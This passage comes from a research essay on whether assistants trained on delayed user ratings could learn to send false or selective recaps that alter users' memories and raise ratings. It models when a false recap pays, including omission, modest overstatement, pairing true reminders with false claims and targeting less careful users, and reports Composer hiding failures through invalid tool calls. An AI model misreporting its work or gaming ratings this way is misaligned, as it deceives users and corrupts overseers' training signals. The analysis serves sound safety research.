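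The usual explanation is that people infer where a memory came from, rather than storing its source as a label. They use features of the memory such as what the thing looked like, when and where they encountered it, and whether they recall the effort of thinking it up. If those features aren't enough, they rely on how familiar the memory feels or how easily it comes to mind. Someone who worked hard on a sentence remembers the effort and may take it as a sign that the idea was hers too.

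This means a user may believe a false recap for two reasons. When an assistant falsely tells her "this was your idea", she would often have made that mistake unprompted, which makes the claim useful to an assistant whose advice has turned out badly. The features that might help her detect a false recap are also unusually weak in a chat. Witnesses in the robbery experiment had to tell a video apart from a conversation, whereas the traveller has to tell apart two sets of messages from the same assistant, in the same window and in much the same style. A week later, remembering a warning may feel the same as remembering being told afterwards that there had been one.

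Zindulka and colleagues also mixed in sentences that participants had never seen. People claimed to remember working on about a quarter of them. This rose to 39% for unseen sentences about problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had chosen distinctive sentences with a proper name in each, such as a proposal for "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp". Participants seem to have relied partly on the topic. A false line in a recap would seem familiar in the same way, since the traveller did discuss fares with the assistant.

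The experiment may overstate the problem for ordinary conversations. Forty similar tasks, with the chatbot switching on and off, are easier to mix up than a single booking. Participants also never received a false account of their work, so the study measures how unreliable their memories were, but not how much a false recap would change them.

### Warnings and corrections

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's notice, which tells users to check important information. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read either a one-sided, AI-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics or an unrelated piece about a radio host. Some readers of the misleading article saw the notice afterwards. Others read a 174-word passage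 before the article, explaining why AI systems produce biased and false statements.

The notice changed neither readers' trust in AI nor the article's influence on their views. The longer warning lowered their trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, debunking the article's claims after people had read it worked better, and only the combination of a prior warning and debunking removed the influence entirely. It also made no significant difference whether readers thought a person or ChatGPT had written the article.

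Spearing and colleagues measured agreement with claims about economics, so their results apply only indirectly to memory. The robbery experiment fits the same pattern, though. Participants knew they were dealing with an AI system, and their trust in it was not significantly related to how many false memories they formed. People with less experience of chatbots were more susceptible, but so were people who said they were more familiar with AI technology in general. The researchers did not test explicit warnings but recommended studying them in future work.

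A general distrust of AI therefore seems to protect people only weakly against a particular false sentence. A specific correction, such as showing the traveller the relevant part of the transcript next to the recap, is more promising. The debunking result suggests this would help even after she had read the false version, but no one has tested it on people's memories of their own conversations with an assistant.

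### How far the results apply to recaps

In both experiments on false information from chatbots, the researchers told the systems to mislead people. This seriously limits what we can conclude about everyday use, but it matters less here because the second condition of the hypothesis concerns only whether a false recap changes what users who receive it believe happened. How often agents produce such recaps unprompted is a separate question.

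The choice of event matters more. Participants watched a stranger's robbery or read an article, whereas a user helps to create her conversation with an assistant. People generally remember material they produced themselves better than material they only read, so the traveller's memory of what she asked for should be better protected than her memory of what the assistant told her, including whether it mentioned the fee. She also has to remember that the fee did not come up. The car and the tattoo were likewise absent from the robbery video, and people accepted such added details fairly often.

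The traveller has more reason for suspicion than the witnesses did, because an assistant that writes "I flagged the fee" is defending its own work, while a police chatbot has no obvious stake in whether a robber had a tattoo. Users who notice this may discount the claim. Users can also check the transcript if the product keeps one and makes it easy to find, whereas participants in the experiments had to answer from memory. Both differences suggest that the laboratory figures are too high for alert users with access to the record. The second difference disappears for users who read the recap and never open the old chat.

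A false recap only has to add a sentence to a conversation that took place, so the current dispute over implanting memories of entire events has limited bearing on it. In the "Lost in the Mall" study of 1995, a quarter of 24 participants reported a childhood episode of getting lost that the researchers had made up. In a larger replication in 2023, 35% did. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis led by researchers at University College London and Royal Holloway, which found that none of the participants in the replication had formed a fully false memory and that half had described real experiences instead. This suggests that a false recap could also draw on real experiences. A traveller who has seen fee warnings on other booking sites could attach one of those memories to the wrong conversation.

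Researchers might try to fill these gaps with simulated users, as Liang and colleagues did for hindsight ratings. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) found that some simulators with limited memory matched people's overall accuracy, and responded to repetition and competing information about as strongly as people do. But none matched people on particular questions, because people misremembered facts where the models forgot them. A simulated traveller would tend to forget a detail that a real one might misremember. The simulated traveller could then accept a recap that a real one would dispute, or fail to make an error that a real one would make even without a recap.

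## When a misleading recap would raise the rating

A recap that changes what the traveller believes about her booking helps the assistant only if the new belief also raises her rating. She might believe the false claim that the assistant warned her about the fee and still give it a two because the flight was bad. Whether false recaps raise ratings depends on how people rate a past experience and how often they notice a false description of it.

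### How people score an experience afterwards

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish several meanings of "utility". Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over an episode, with every moment weighted equally. Remembered utility is how a person judges the whole episode afterwards. They show how poor a guide memory can be by imagining a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps at each shock, forgets it by the next morning, and doesn't mind which toaster he uses.

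A delayed rating measures remembered utility. The theory behind hindsight feedback uses something closer to total utility, since it adds up what the user gets at each step after the conversation. A recap sent after the trip can change how the traveller judges it without changing what happened to her.

Remembered utility differs from the total in a fairly regular way. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people watched 16 short, plotless films, half pleasant (a coral reef, for example) and half unpleasant (an amputation). They moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then rated how much pleasure or discomfort each film had given them overall. The average of the knob readings at the most intense moment and during the final moments predicted the overall ratings well, with mean correlations of 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. This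 result is called the peak-end finding. Some viewers saw a version of about 45 seconds and others saw one of about two minutes. Length made almost no difference to the overall ratings once the researchers controlled for the peak-end average.

Patients in a Toronto hospital showed the same pattern. They reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the total pain. The peak-end average correlated with that rating at 0.67, and the length of the procedure at only 0.03, although some procedures took far longer than others. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. The patients who had the extra minute rated the procedure significantly better.

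A recap is often the last thing that happens before a rating, so it could work like that extra minute. A courteous, competent message might raise the score just because it is a good ending, without changing what the traveller remembers of the conversation. Higher ratings after recaps would therefore be poor evidence of distortion. Researchers would have to compare false recaps with honest ones that were equally pleasant to read.

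The peak-end finding has limits. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation between patients' ratings. The experiments also dealt with pain and pleasure, not with whether a doctor had kept a promise. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that people readily agree duration matters when someone draws their attention to it. *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Loewenstein and Ariely, 2000) notes that people also care whether an experience improves or deteriorates. The question "did the assistant tell you about all fees before booking?" will probably get a different kind of judgement from a request for an overall score.

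Having an observer give the rating may not help much. The doctors who performed the colonoscopies also gave little weight to how long the discomfort lasted when they judged patients' overall discomfort.

### How a conversation's course affects satisfaction

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) found in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* that the order of events also matters in conversations with AI. They analysed about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". They represented each message as a point in a space where messages with similar meanings lie close together, then measured each conversation's path through that space and the timing of replies.

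A model given these measurements but not the text picked the better-rated of two conversations 68% of the time. A language model given the full transcripts was right 70% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 80%. Satisfaction was lowest when an erratic exchange followed a relevant first reply, and highest when a steady exchange followed a poor one. Gooding and Grefenstette take the second result as a sign that users reward recovery from an early mistake.

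These are correlations, and something else about the tasks could explain them. If the interpretation is right, though, an assistant might raise its rating with a recap that describes a problem and an invented recovery from it. For example, it could write "the first fares had poor conditions, so I kept looking until I found a better one" when it had carelessly booked the first fare it found. Gooding and Grefenstette studied how conversations actually developed, so their results can't show whether an invented recovery would please users as much as a real one.

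### An advertisement seen after the tasting

Marketing research offers better evidence that a later message can change both memory and evaluation. In *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory*, Braun (1999) studied advertising that people see after trying a product. According to Chicago Booth's *Accentuate the Positive*, participants drank orange juice spiked with salt and vinegar to make it taste terrible, and those who then watched advertisements for the juice remembered it as tasting good.

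Braun explains this as a failure of source memory. The advertisement's words and images are so recent that people confuse them with their own memories of the drink. Motivation may also contribute, if people search their memories for whatever agrees with the message they have just seen.

The result weakens two reasons for thinking that users would resist a self-serving recap: that people know their own experience, and that they discount claims from someone with an interest in the matter. The advertisement changed what participants remembered even though they had tasted the juice themselves a short time before, and even though everyone knows that an advertiser wants to sell juice.

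But taste is a matter of degree, and participants had no record of it to consult. Remembering a drink as good is also an evaluation, whereas remembering a warning about a fee is a belief about a fact, and the traveller still has to judge from it how well the assistant served her. So the experiment is closer to the recap "we found you a great deal" than to "I flagged the fee". Such vague praise is also harder to catch, since no line in the transcript contradicts it.

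### Summaries that change a decision

AI summaries can change people's judgements even when no advertiser is involved. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that language models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the overall sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases. To test how such changes affect readers, they had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, and picked examples with extreme changes in tone (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*).

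The summaries in this test had wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews positive. People who read them said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The published abstract describes this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. The summaries also raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%, according to Alessa and colleagues' reply to their peer reviewers.

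These readers had never used the products and saw only one version of the text, so they had nothing to weigh against the summary. The traveller has at least some memory of her own conversation. The readers were also making hypothetical choices about the future, whereas she is judging something that has already happened. A recap should therefore affect her rating less than the summaries affected their choices.

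AI summaries also don't skew positive by default. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, and the figure was almost the same for all four models. Some of those may be labelling errors, because the model that classified sentiment agreed with reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time.

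Reward training could still select for that 4% if overly favourable recaps earned better ratings. But the models were small or are now old, so current assistants may summarise more faithfully.

### A simple payoff model

Economists have already treated altered memories as potentially profitable. A model by Shapiro, which Chicago Booth describes, applies laboratory findings on advertising and memory to firms' decisions about how much to advertise. The much cruder model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how a false recap compares with an accurate one. Its results are not estimates for any real product.

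Suppose the user's rating is a weighted average of the service she recollects, M, and the quality that the outcome shows her, O:

R = (1 − v)M + vO

The model uses five quantities:

- d is the number of rating points by which the recap overstates the quality of the service.
- a is the weight the recap carries in her recollection, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she believes all of it).
- v is the weight that evidence from the outcome carries in the rating, also from 0 to 1.
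- p is the probability that she catches the misstatement before she rates.
- c is the number of points she then takes off, counting down from the inflated rating.

The recap raises M by ad, which raises the rating by (1 − v)ad. Being caught costs pc on average, so:

Net gain = (1 − v)ad − pc

For example, a recap might overstate the service by two points (d = 2) and have a weight of 0.3 in the user's recollection. If outcome evidence makes up half of the rating (v = 0.5), the gross gain is 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3 points. If a user who catches the misstatement takes off two points (c = 2), the recap breaks even at a 15% chance of being caught, where the expected cost is also 0.3 points. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is 0.1 points and the net gain is 0.2 points.

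If the outcome instead counts for 90% of the rating, the gross gain falls to 0.06 points and the break-even chance of being caught falls to 3%. At the same 5% chance of being caught, the false recap lowers the rating by 0.04 points on average, so training would discourage it.

No one has measured these quantities for recaps. The value of 0.3 for a is of the same order as the gap in false memories between misled and unmisled witnesses on the first day of the robbery experiment. With the smaller gap a week later, about 0.16, the break-even chance of being caught would be 8% instead of 15%. The number of points a user would deduct after catching a false recap is just as uncertain. Users can be furious about false reports, but someone who takes a false line for an honest mistake might deduct only half a point. The recap would then raise the average rating unless more than 60% of users caught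 it.

The model also assumes that a and p stay the same however large the overstatement is. A recap that claims far too much should be less believable and easier to catch, so the false recap that raises the rating most is probably one that overstates modestly. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that they had not established how the effect on readers grows with the size of the change, and no study of recaps has established this either.

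An average detection rate can hide some of the incentive to mislead. Suppose half of all users would catch the false line 28% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The average is 15%, so an assistant that sent the same false recap to everyone would gain nothing. If it could tell the groups apart and misled only the less careful users, it would gain 0.26 points on each of them.

### Where a false recap pays

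The table shows the formula's results for four kinds of case. Only the size of the overstatement and the weight of the outcome vary, while a stays at 0.3 and c at 2. The values are again invented.

| Case | d | v | Gross gain | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 2 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Shared blame | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Advice that is hard to judge | 2 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 27% |
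| Omission | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 7.5% |

A false recap is unlikely to raise the rating when the user can see the failure. If the assistant writes that it booked an aisle seat and the traveller finds herself by the window, the actual seat affects her rating more than the recap does, and it also shows her that the recap was false. Ratings fell once shoppers saw that a product lacked the feature they needed, and a message insisting that it had the feature would have done little to prevent the drop. Delayed ratings work best in these cases, provided users see the outcome before they give the rating.

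The traveller's card statement shows the fee but not whether the assistant warned her about it, so she can't use it to check a recap that shifts blame onto her. Half of her rating might reflect the loss itself, which the recap can't change, and the other half her view of how the assistant behaved. She may resist a story that makes the loss partly her own fault, which would lower a. If she finds out that the story is false, she may also be angrier than she would be about an exaggerated fare comparison, which would raise c. The figures in the table may therefore overstate what the assistant would gain by shifting blame.

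When advice is hard to judge, the user learns very little from the outcome. A tenant sends her landlord a letter that an assistant drafted, and the landlord agrees to return half of the deposit. She can't tell whether a better letter would have recovered all of it. If the assistant later describes half as an excellent result in such disputes, her rating will depend heavily on that description. Waiting another week wouldn't help, because she still wouldn't know what a better letter would have achieved. She would need a lawyer's opinion or a record of how similar disputes ended.

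A recap can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. The recap might read "I compared fares, booked the 9:40 flight and sent your confirmation", which matches the transcript but leaves out that the assistant never looked at the cancellation terms. To notice the problem, the traveller would have to think of something the assistant should have done and then see that it is missing from both the recap and the chat. Sometimes the transcript also lacks the information the recap omits. The shopper who overpaid for a dishwasher wouldn't find the cheaper model's features in her transcript, because only the assistant had the table.

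An omission probably misleads less than a false claim, so its d in the table is smaller. But its chance of being caught may be close to zero. With these numbers, leaving the failure out earns 0.15 points, while the false claim in the shared-blame case earns 0.3 minus twice its chance of being caught. The omission therefore earns more when the false claim's chance of being caught exceeds 7.5%. Making transcripts easier to check could therefore push training towards selective recaps instead of honest ones. To counter that, a developer would have to score recaps for what they leave out and give the scorers access to the agent's logs.

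### How often users reread the transcript

Whether a misleading recap would raise the rating depends largely on how often users check the recap against the old conversation. No published study appears to measure this. Companies that run chat products could find out how often users reopen old conversations from their usage records, but none is known to have released such figures.

In the model, a user whose memory of the conversation has faded catches the false line only if she opens the old chat before rating and notices the discrepancy. Suppose half of those who look notice it. If 10% of users look, the chance of being caught is 5%, and the false recap in the main example gains 0.2 points. The gain falls to zero if 30% look.

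The figure may well be low, because people read summaries to avoid reading the original. A user who is happy with the result has no reason to be suspicious, and a suspicious user may have to scroll through a long chat or listen to a recording of a spoken one. Some users will also ask the assistant instead of checking the original themselves. But people do look for evidence when they have lost money, so a disputed fee would probably send the traveller back to the chat.

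The timing of the check also matters. If the traveller discovers the false line a week after giving a rating of four, the company may lose her as a customer, but the four remains in the training data unless she can revise it. For training purposes, p includes only what users find out before they rate.

A company can raise that number by showing the relevant messages beside each claim on the rating screen. "I flagged the fee" with no message beside it would look odd even to a hurried reader. This protects users against false claims about the conversation, but it does little for the tenant, who can't tell how good the letter was even by reading everything the assistant wrote.

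### What an honest recap can earn

An accurate recap may also raise ratings, because people forget help as well as failures. Three days after the booking, the traveller may no longer remember that the assistant noticed her passport was about to expire. Reminding her raises her rating and makes it fairer.

By the same formula, an honest recap raises her rating by (1 − v)ag, where g is the value, in points, of the real help she has forgotten. It carries almost no risk, because a user who checks will find that it is true. In the main example, an honest recap of forgotten help worth one point would add 0.15 to the rating, compared with 0.2 for the false recap at a 5% chance of being caught. The honest recap adds more once the forgotten help is worth more than about 1.3 points. It adds the least after a poor performance, when there was little help to forget.

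An assistant can also combine the two, by reminding the traveller about her passport and then falsely claiming that it flagged the fee. If both effects hold in full, the combined message adds 0.35 points to the rating, and the true part may make the false part more believable. Honest reminders reduce the incentive to mislead mainly when they leave the rating no room to rise. If a reminder about the passport has already brought the rating to five on a five-point scale, a false claim about the fee can only lower it.

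## How training would credit a recap, and how late rewards arrive today

Suppose a false recap raises the traveller's rating by 0.2 points, as in the main example above. The agent will write more recaps like it only if the training method credits the recap's words for the increase. That depends mostly on which messages the company stores in the same training example as the rating, and engineers may choose these messages for reasons unrelated to recaps.

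### The update rule for a whole trajectory

The rule given at the start covers one output with one score. An agent usually produces many outputs before anyone scores it, and researchers call the whole sequence a trajectory. For a trajectory of T outputs, the rule becomes a sum:

Δθ ∝ Σ Ψₜ · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ), summed from t = 1 to t = T

The subscript t numbers the agent's turns, and Ψₜ is the credit given to its output at turn t. A message outside the trajectory has no term in the sum, so the rating can't directly reinforce it, even if that message is the only reason for the rating.

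Developers can also leave text out of the sum on purpose. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate simulated apps and excludes the apps' replies from the sum, since the agent didn't write them. A company could exclude recaps in the same way. The recaps would still influence the rating, but the rating would no longer train the agent to write them.

The rule is easiest to see with a single output. Tab, a model in the AI code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained on this reward learns to show nothing when p is lower, although nobody programmed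 that threshold into it. The user's keypress follows within moments, so it is clear which suggestion earned the reward. Credit is harder to assign to a recap because the rating comes after both the booking and the recap.

### Where the recap sits in relation to the rating

If the traveller books, reads the recap and gives her rating in one session, the trajectory normally includes all of the agent's messages, so both the booking and the recap receive credit. The same is true when an agent spends an hour on an errand and then reports back in the same thread.

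Now suppose she books on Monday, gets the recap in a new chat on Thursday and rates the assistant that afternoon. If the company files her rating under Monday's conversation, the recap gets no credit. Training on Monday's chats may still change Thursday's recaps, because the same parameters produce both, but it wouldn't systematically make them false. It could make them more frequent. If users who receive summaries give better ratings, Monday's offer to "send you a summary before you fly" gets credit for those ratings, and the agent will make that offer more often.

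In this arrangement, the false recap also earns Monday's failure to mention the fee a better score than it deserves, so training does less to correct that failure.

If the company instead files the rating under Thursday's chat, where the traveller gave it, the recap gets all the credit and the booking gets none. A rating button under the recap would have this effect. The company might believe it was collecting hindsight ratings of its bookings when it was training only how the agent describes them.

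A single reward could also cover everything the agent does for one customer over several weeks. Every recap in that period would then receive credit, along with hundreds of other messages, and it would be hard to tell which of them affected the reward.

Learning can build up over weeks even when each reward covers a single reply. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, left the chat model unchanged and learned only which stored notes about a user to put in front of it. After each reply, a simple rule turned words such as "thanks" or "redo" in the user's next message into a reward. The reward moved a set of numbers kept for that user towards or away from the notes just used, and those numbers carried over to later sessions. Because a bad reply might have other causes, another rule scaled each update by how likely the notes were to be responsible.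 Without this scaling, the numbers grew too large and drifted. The users were simulated and the tasks were maths and code, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real people respond to an account of their past.

If a separate summariser model writes the recaps, updating the booking agent doesn't change the summariser's parameters. As long as the company never trains the summariser on ratings, it can't learn from them to distort recaps. The agent could still learn to write messages that make it look better once summarised, such as a vague remark about fees that the summariser turns into a clear warning.

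If the company does train the summariser on ratings, the summariser can earn a better rating only by changing the description, whereas the agent can also earn one by finding a better fare.

Some developers use one model both to do the work and to summarize it. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, condenses its own earlier work when it runs out of space. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain that the final reward also applies to these summaries, though the agent reads them, not the user.

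### Whether a late position earns more credit

Reinforcement learning methods often give an output less credit the longer the reward takes to follow. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard formula for this:

ĝₜ = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ, summed from k = t to k = T

Before any baseline is subtracted, the credit at turn t is the sum of all rewards from that turn on, with each reward multiplied by the discount γ once for every turn of delay. If the only reward is a rating R at the final turn T, the credit is γᵀ⁻ᵗR. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, work done 40 turns before the rating gets a weight of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, while a recap 2 turns before the rating gets 0.95², or about 0.90.

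Discounting could favour the recap even when the recap affects the rating less. Suppose mentioning the fee before booking would raise the rating by a full point, five times the gain from the false recap. After discounting, the early warning is worth 0.13 points and the recap 0.18, so training would push harder towards the false recap. The discount depends on the number of turns, not days, so three days of silence between booking and recap would add nothing to it.

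Most current methods for language models don't discount this way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, notes that two widely used methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, give the same credit to every token (a fragment of text the model writes). One wrong action at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. According to *How Much, Then Where* (2026), agents in training almost always receive a single reward at the end, based on the outcome.

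One exception is GiGPO, a method that uses a discount of 0.95 by default. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this discount with three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, on tasks such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. When they removed the discount from their own method, ProCredit, the share of tasks completed rose by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Removing it from GiGPO raised the share by about 6 and 17 points at the two larger sizes and hardly changed it at the smallest.

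Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to discounting, which gives the same early step less credit in a long successful attempt than in a short one. The model therefore learns to take fewer steps, even when harder tasks require them. This gives developers a practical reason, unrelated to honesty, to avoid discounting. With equal credit for every step, a false recap could still be reinforced, but the early warning would keep its fivefold advantage.

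Some methods go further and try to identify which turn produced the result. ProCredit runs a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the turn for the change in the share of checks passed. In the alarm task, reading the list of alarms earns no progress reward, and changing the time earns a third of the total available. A message claiming that the alarms are off also earns no progress reward, because it changes no alarm, but it still shares in the score for the whole attempt.

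Nobody can run such a check on a traveller's satisfaction. A developer might instead use a model to predict the traveller's rating after each turn, and the prediction could jump when the false recap appears. The method would then credit the recap for the jump, more precisely than equal credit would. Finer credit assignment protects users only if it measures something that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that progress must come from the environment and not from the model's own predictions.

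Developers can also train a single message directly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the final reward for a long run as a noisy signal of where something went wrong. To address this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the problem message, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities when the hint is absent, for that turn only. Cursor used this method on coding style and communication, among other behaviours. A hint reading "report only what the log confirms" might counter an incentive to misreport, but Cursor doesn't describe that use.

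### How many ratings it takes

Ratings vary for many reasons besides the recap, such as a delayed flight or a generous mood. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the average ratings of two groups of n users has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/n). A true gain of 0.2 points equals two standard errors when n is 450, which means 450 rated false recaps and 450 rated honest ones. Even with that many ratings, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

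The number needed grows with the square of how small the gain is:

| Comparison | True gain | Ratings needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| A false recap with an honest one | 0.2 | 450 |
| The same, after a failure the user can see (ignoring the cost of being caught) | 0.06 | 5,000 |
| An agent that sends one false recap in ten with one that sends none | 0.02 | 45,000 |
| Accounts with one false recap in twenty and accounts with none, where each recap counts equally | 0.01 | 180,000 |

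The arithmetic of a significance test also determines whether the average update points in a consistent direction, even though training doesn't run such a test. With too few ratings, chance changes the agent's recaps more than their true effect on ratings does.

False recaps may also be rare at first. If one recap in a hundred is false, the average rating for honest recaps is known almost exactly, so 225 false ones are enough. Collecting those takes 22,500 rated recaps, or 2.25 million recaps in total if only one user in a hundred leaves a rating. A small company would never produce that many, but a mass-market one could. Cursor's Tab model was handling over 400 million requests a day as of September 2025, according to Jain.

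These figures assume that false and honest recaps go to similar users. If a product sends recaps only to people who complain, the recaps will look harmful in its records even if they help. Zhang proves that a text record can be insufficient to tell whether an action helped or hurt. In an adapted version of the proof, half of all users are annoyed in a way the record doesn't show, exactly those users get the recap, and everyone gives a four. The recap may have raised the annoyed users' ratings, or it may have done nothing for them and would have irritated everyone else if they had received it. An agent that varies its wording at random avoids this problem, because chance decides which users get which version.

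Delay also makes training harder because, as Jain explains, the update is only correct for outputs from the model currently in training. Cursor therefore releases a new version of Tab and collects fresh data from it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer can get a new version every five hours. On that schedule, the company would have replaced the model about 14 times before a rating arrived three days after the interaction.

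A developer can partly correct for old data by weighting each output by how much more or less likely the new model is to write it than the old model was, usually with a limit on the weight's effect. Jackson and colleagues say that their rewards are noisy even with fresh data and need large batches, and that old data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimising. A company that wanted to train on delayed ratings would have to update less often or use old data, which is probably one reason so few do it.

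### Keeping the version with the better late ratings

A company can reward false recaps without computing a gradient from any delayed rating. It can train several versions of an assistant by other means, give each to a random group of users, and release the version with the best delayed ratings. The ratings apply to the whole version, so no one has to decide which message earned them. This selection can therefore reward false recaps in later sessions, recaps that the company excluded from training, and recaps by a separate summariser if that also differs between versions.

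Developers already use live data to choose between model versions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a coding assistant on user feedback, recommends deploying a new model if its acceptance rate is higher than the old one's. In Cursor's comparisons for Composer 1.5, agents' edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

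Whether an edit survives is a fairly late signal, but an agent's account of its work could influence it too. A programmer who reads "all tests pass" may leave a bad edit alone, which would raise the survival rate. Cursor's figures contain no evidence that this happened.

Selection is imprecise because two versions that differ in their recaps will also differ in how well they book flights. A version whose better bookings add 0.1 points will beat one whose false recaps add 0.02. The company also learns only which of a few versions won, whereas gradient training uses information from every rated output. The risk is greatest when the versions do the work about equally well, since their recaps could then decide the result. Repeating the selection many times would also increase the risk.

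Developers can also consider more than ratings when selecting which version to release. Cursor tests each new Composer version before release and holds it back if it has become noticeably worse. A company could add a test to this step that compares recaps with transcripts, and refuse to release a version that failed, however good its ratings were.

### What developers reward now

Published work that trains models on users' reactions mostly uses reactions to the latest reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply from its Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, given up to ten turns of the conversation. Meta used the predictions as one of three rewards, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The reward model also learned a bias against safe replies, which filtering its training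 data barely reduced. OpenAI's GPT-4o update likewise used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies the user had just read.

A practical way to use delayed ratings would be for the company to collect them for a month, train a reward model to predict them, and then use that model to score new text without waiting. The false recap would gain from this if the reward model's input included it. Adding the original conversation to the input would provide everything needed to detect the lie, but the model is trained to predict the traveller's rating, so an accurate model would still give the recap a high score if travellers tend to believe such recaps.

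*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which trains a model on what users say after its replies. The paper reports that in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, 26.5% of users' messages were repeat attempts at a request, with some feedback included, while only 1.25% were praise. One version of RLHI has the model rewrite the reply that prompted the feedback and trains it to prefer the rewrite. The other generates 64 replies to a request and uses a reward model to rank them based on a "persona", a summary of what the user has liked in past conversations.

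The feedback in RLHI arrives with the next message, and training uses stored conversations, so it would not reward a recap sent days later. The persona is more relevant to the hypothesis because it is an account of the past that the grader reads. Jin and colleagues had a language model write it from the user's history, and no one trained that model to make the persona flattering. If the assistant in training wrote the persona and received credit for it, the assistant could influence its own reward by describing the user as someone who likes what it already does.

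Companies can also infer satisfaction from users' behaviour. For *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,589 ratings of AI summaries in a search engine through a questionnaire shown directly under the summary. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict these ratings from clicks, viewing times and follow-up searches. The training improved only the predictor, not the summaries, but a company could use such a predictor as a reward.

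Training on product use comes closer to a delayed rating. Composer's users generally respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor turns their responses into rewards. Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer learned to exploit this. At first, Cursor discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept its failures out of the training data. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

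Neither behaviour misstates the past, but the broken calls closely resemble a possible problem with delayed ratings. Ratings are optional, so users who don't give one are missing from the data. A recap that leaves a disappointed user just satisfied enough not to complain would raise the average by preventing a bad rating.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done, and that each exploit works as a bug report. This is reasonable for exploits that users or engineers notice. Cursor caught the clarifying questions because its monitoring showed the number of edits falling. But a successful false recap leaves the user satisfied and causes no obvious drop in anything a company routinely counts.

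Cursor also plans to learn from longer tasks, in which an agent works in the background and the user returns every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be "less frequent but also crisper", because the user judges a complete outcome. The user will probably start by reading the agent's recap of what it did. This is the closest any published plan comes to the hypothesis, since the user waits for hours and then reads a recap just before judging the work. The reward may apply to the recap as well as the work, but Cursor hasn't said whether it will. The user still has the code, however, and can run it.

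A task can take many turns and still be scored promptly. Zhang notes that agents training on practice tasks often take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and Composer once took 170 to get the game Doom running on an unusual system. But the score comes as soon as the run ends. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. No one has had time to forget anything, and a false report can't make a failing test pass. Additional rewards for good communication could still reward a false report if they score how it reads without checking it against the work. A booking that takes only two messages, by contrast, can be rated three weeks later. More turns spread the reward more thinly, but how much the user has forgotten depends on how many days have passed.

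The table compares these practices. "Record" means the conversation or the work itself, as opposed to an account of it.

| Practice | What earns the reward | Delay | Recap to the user in between? | Does the grader see the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
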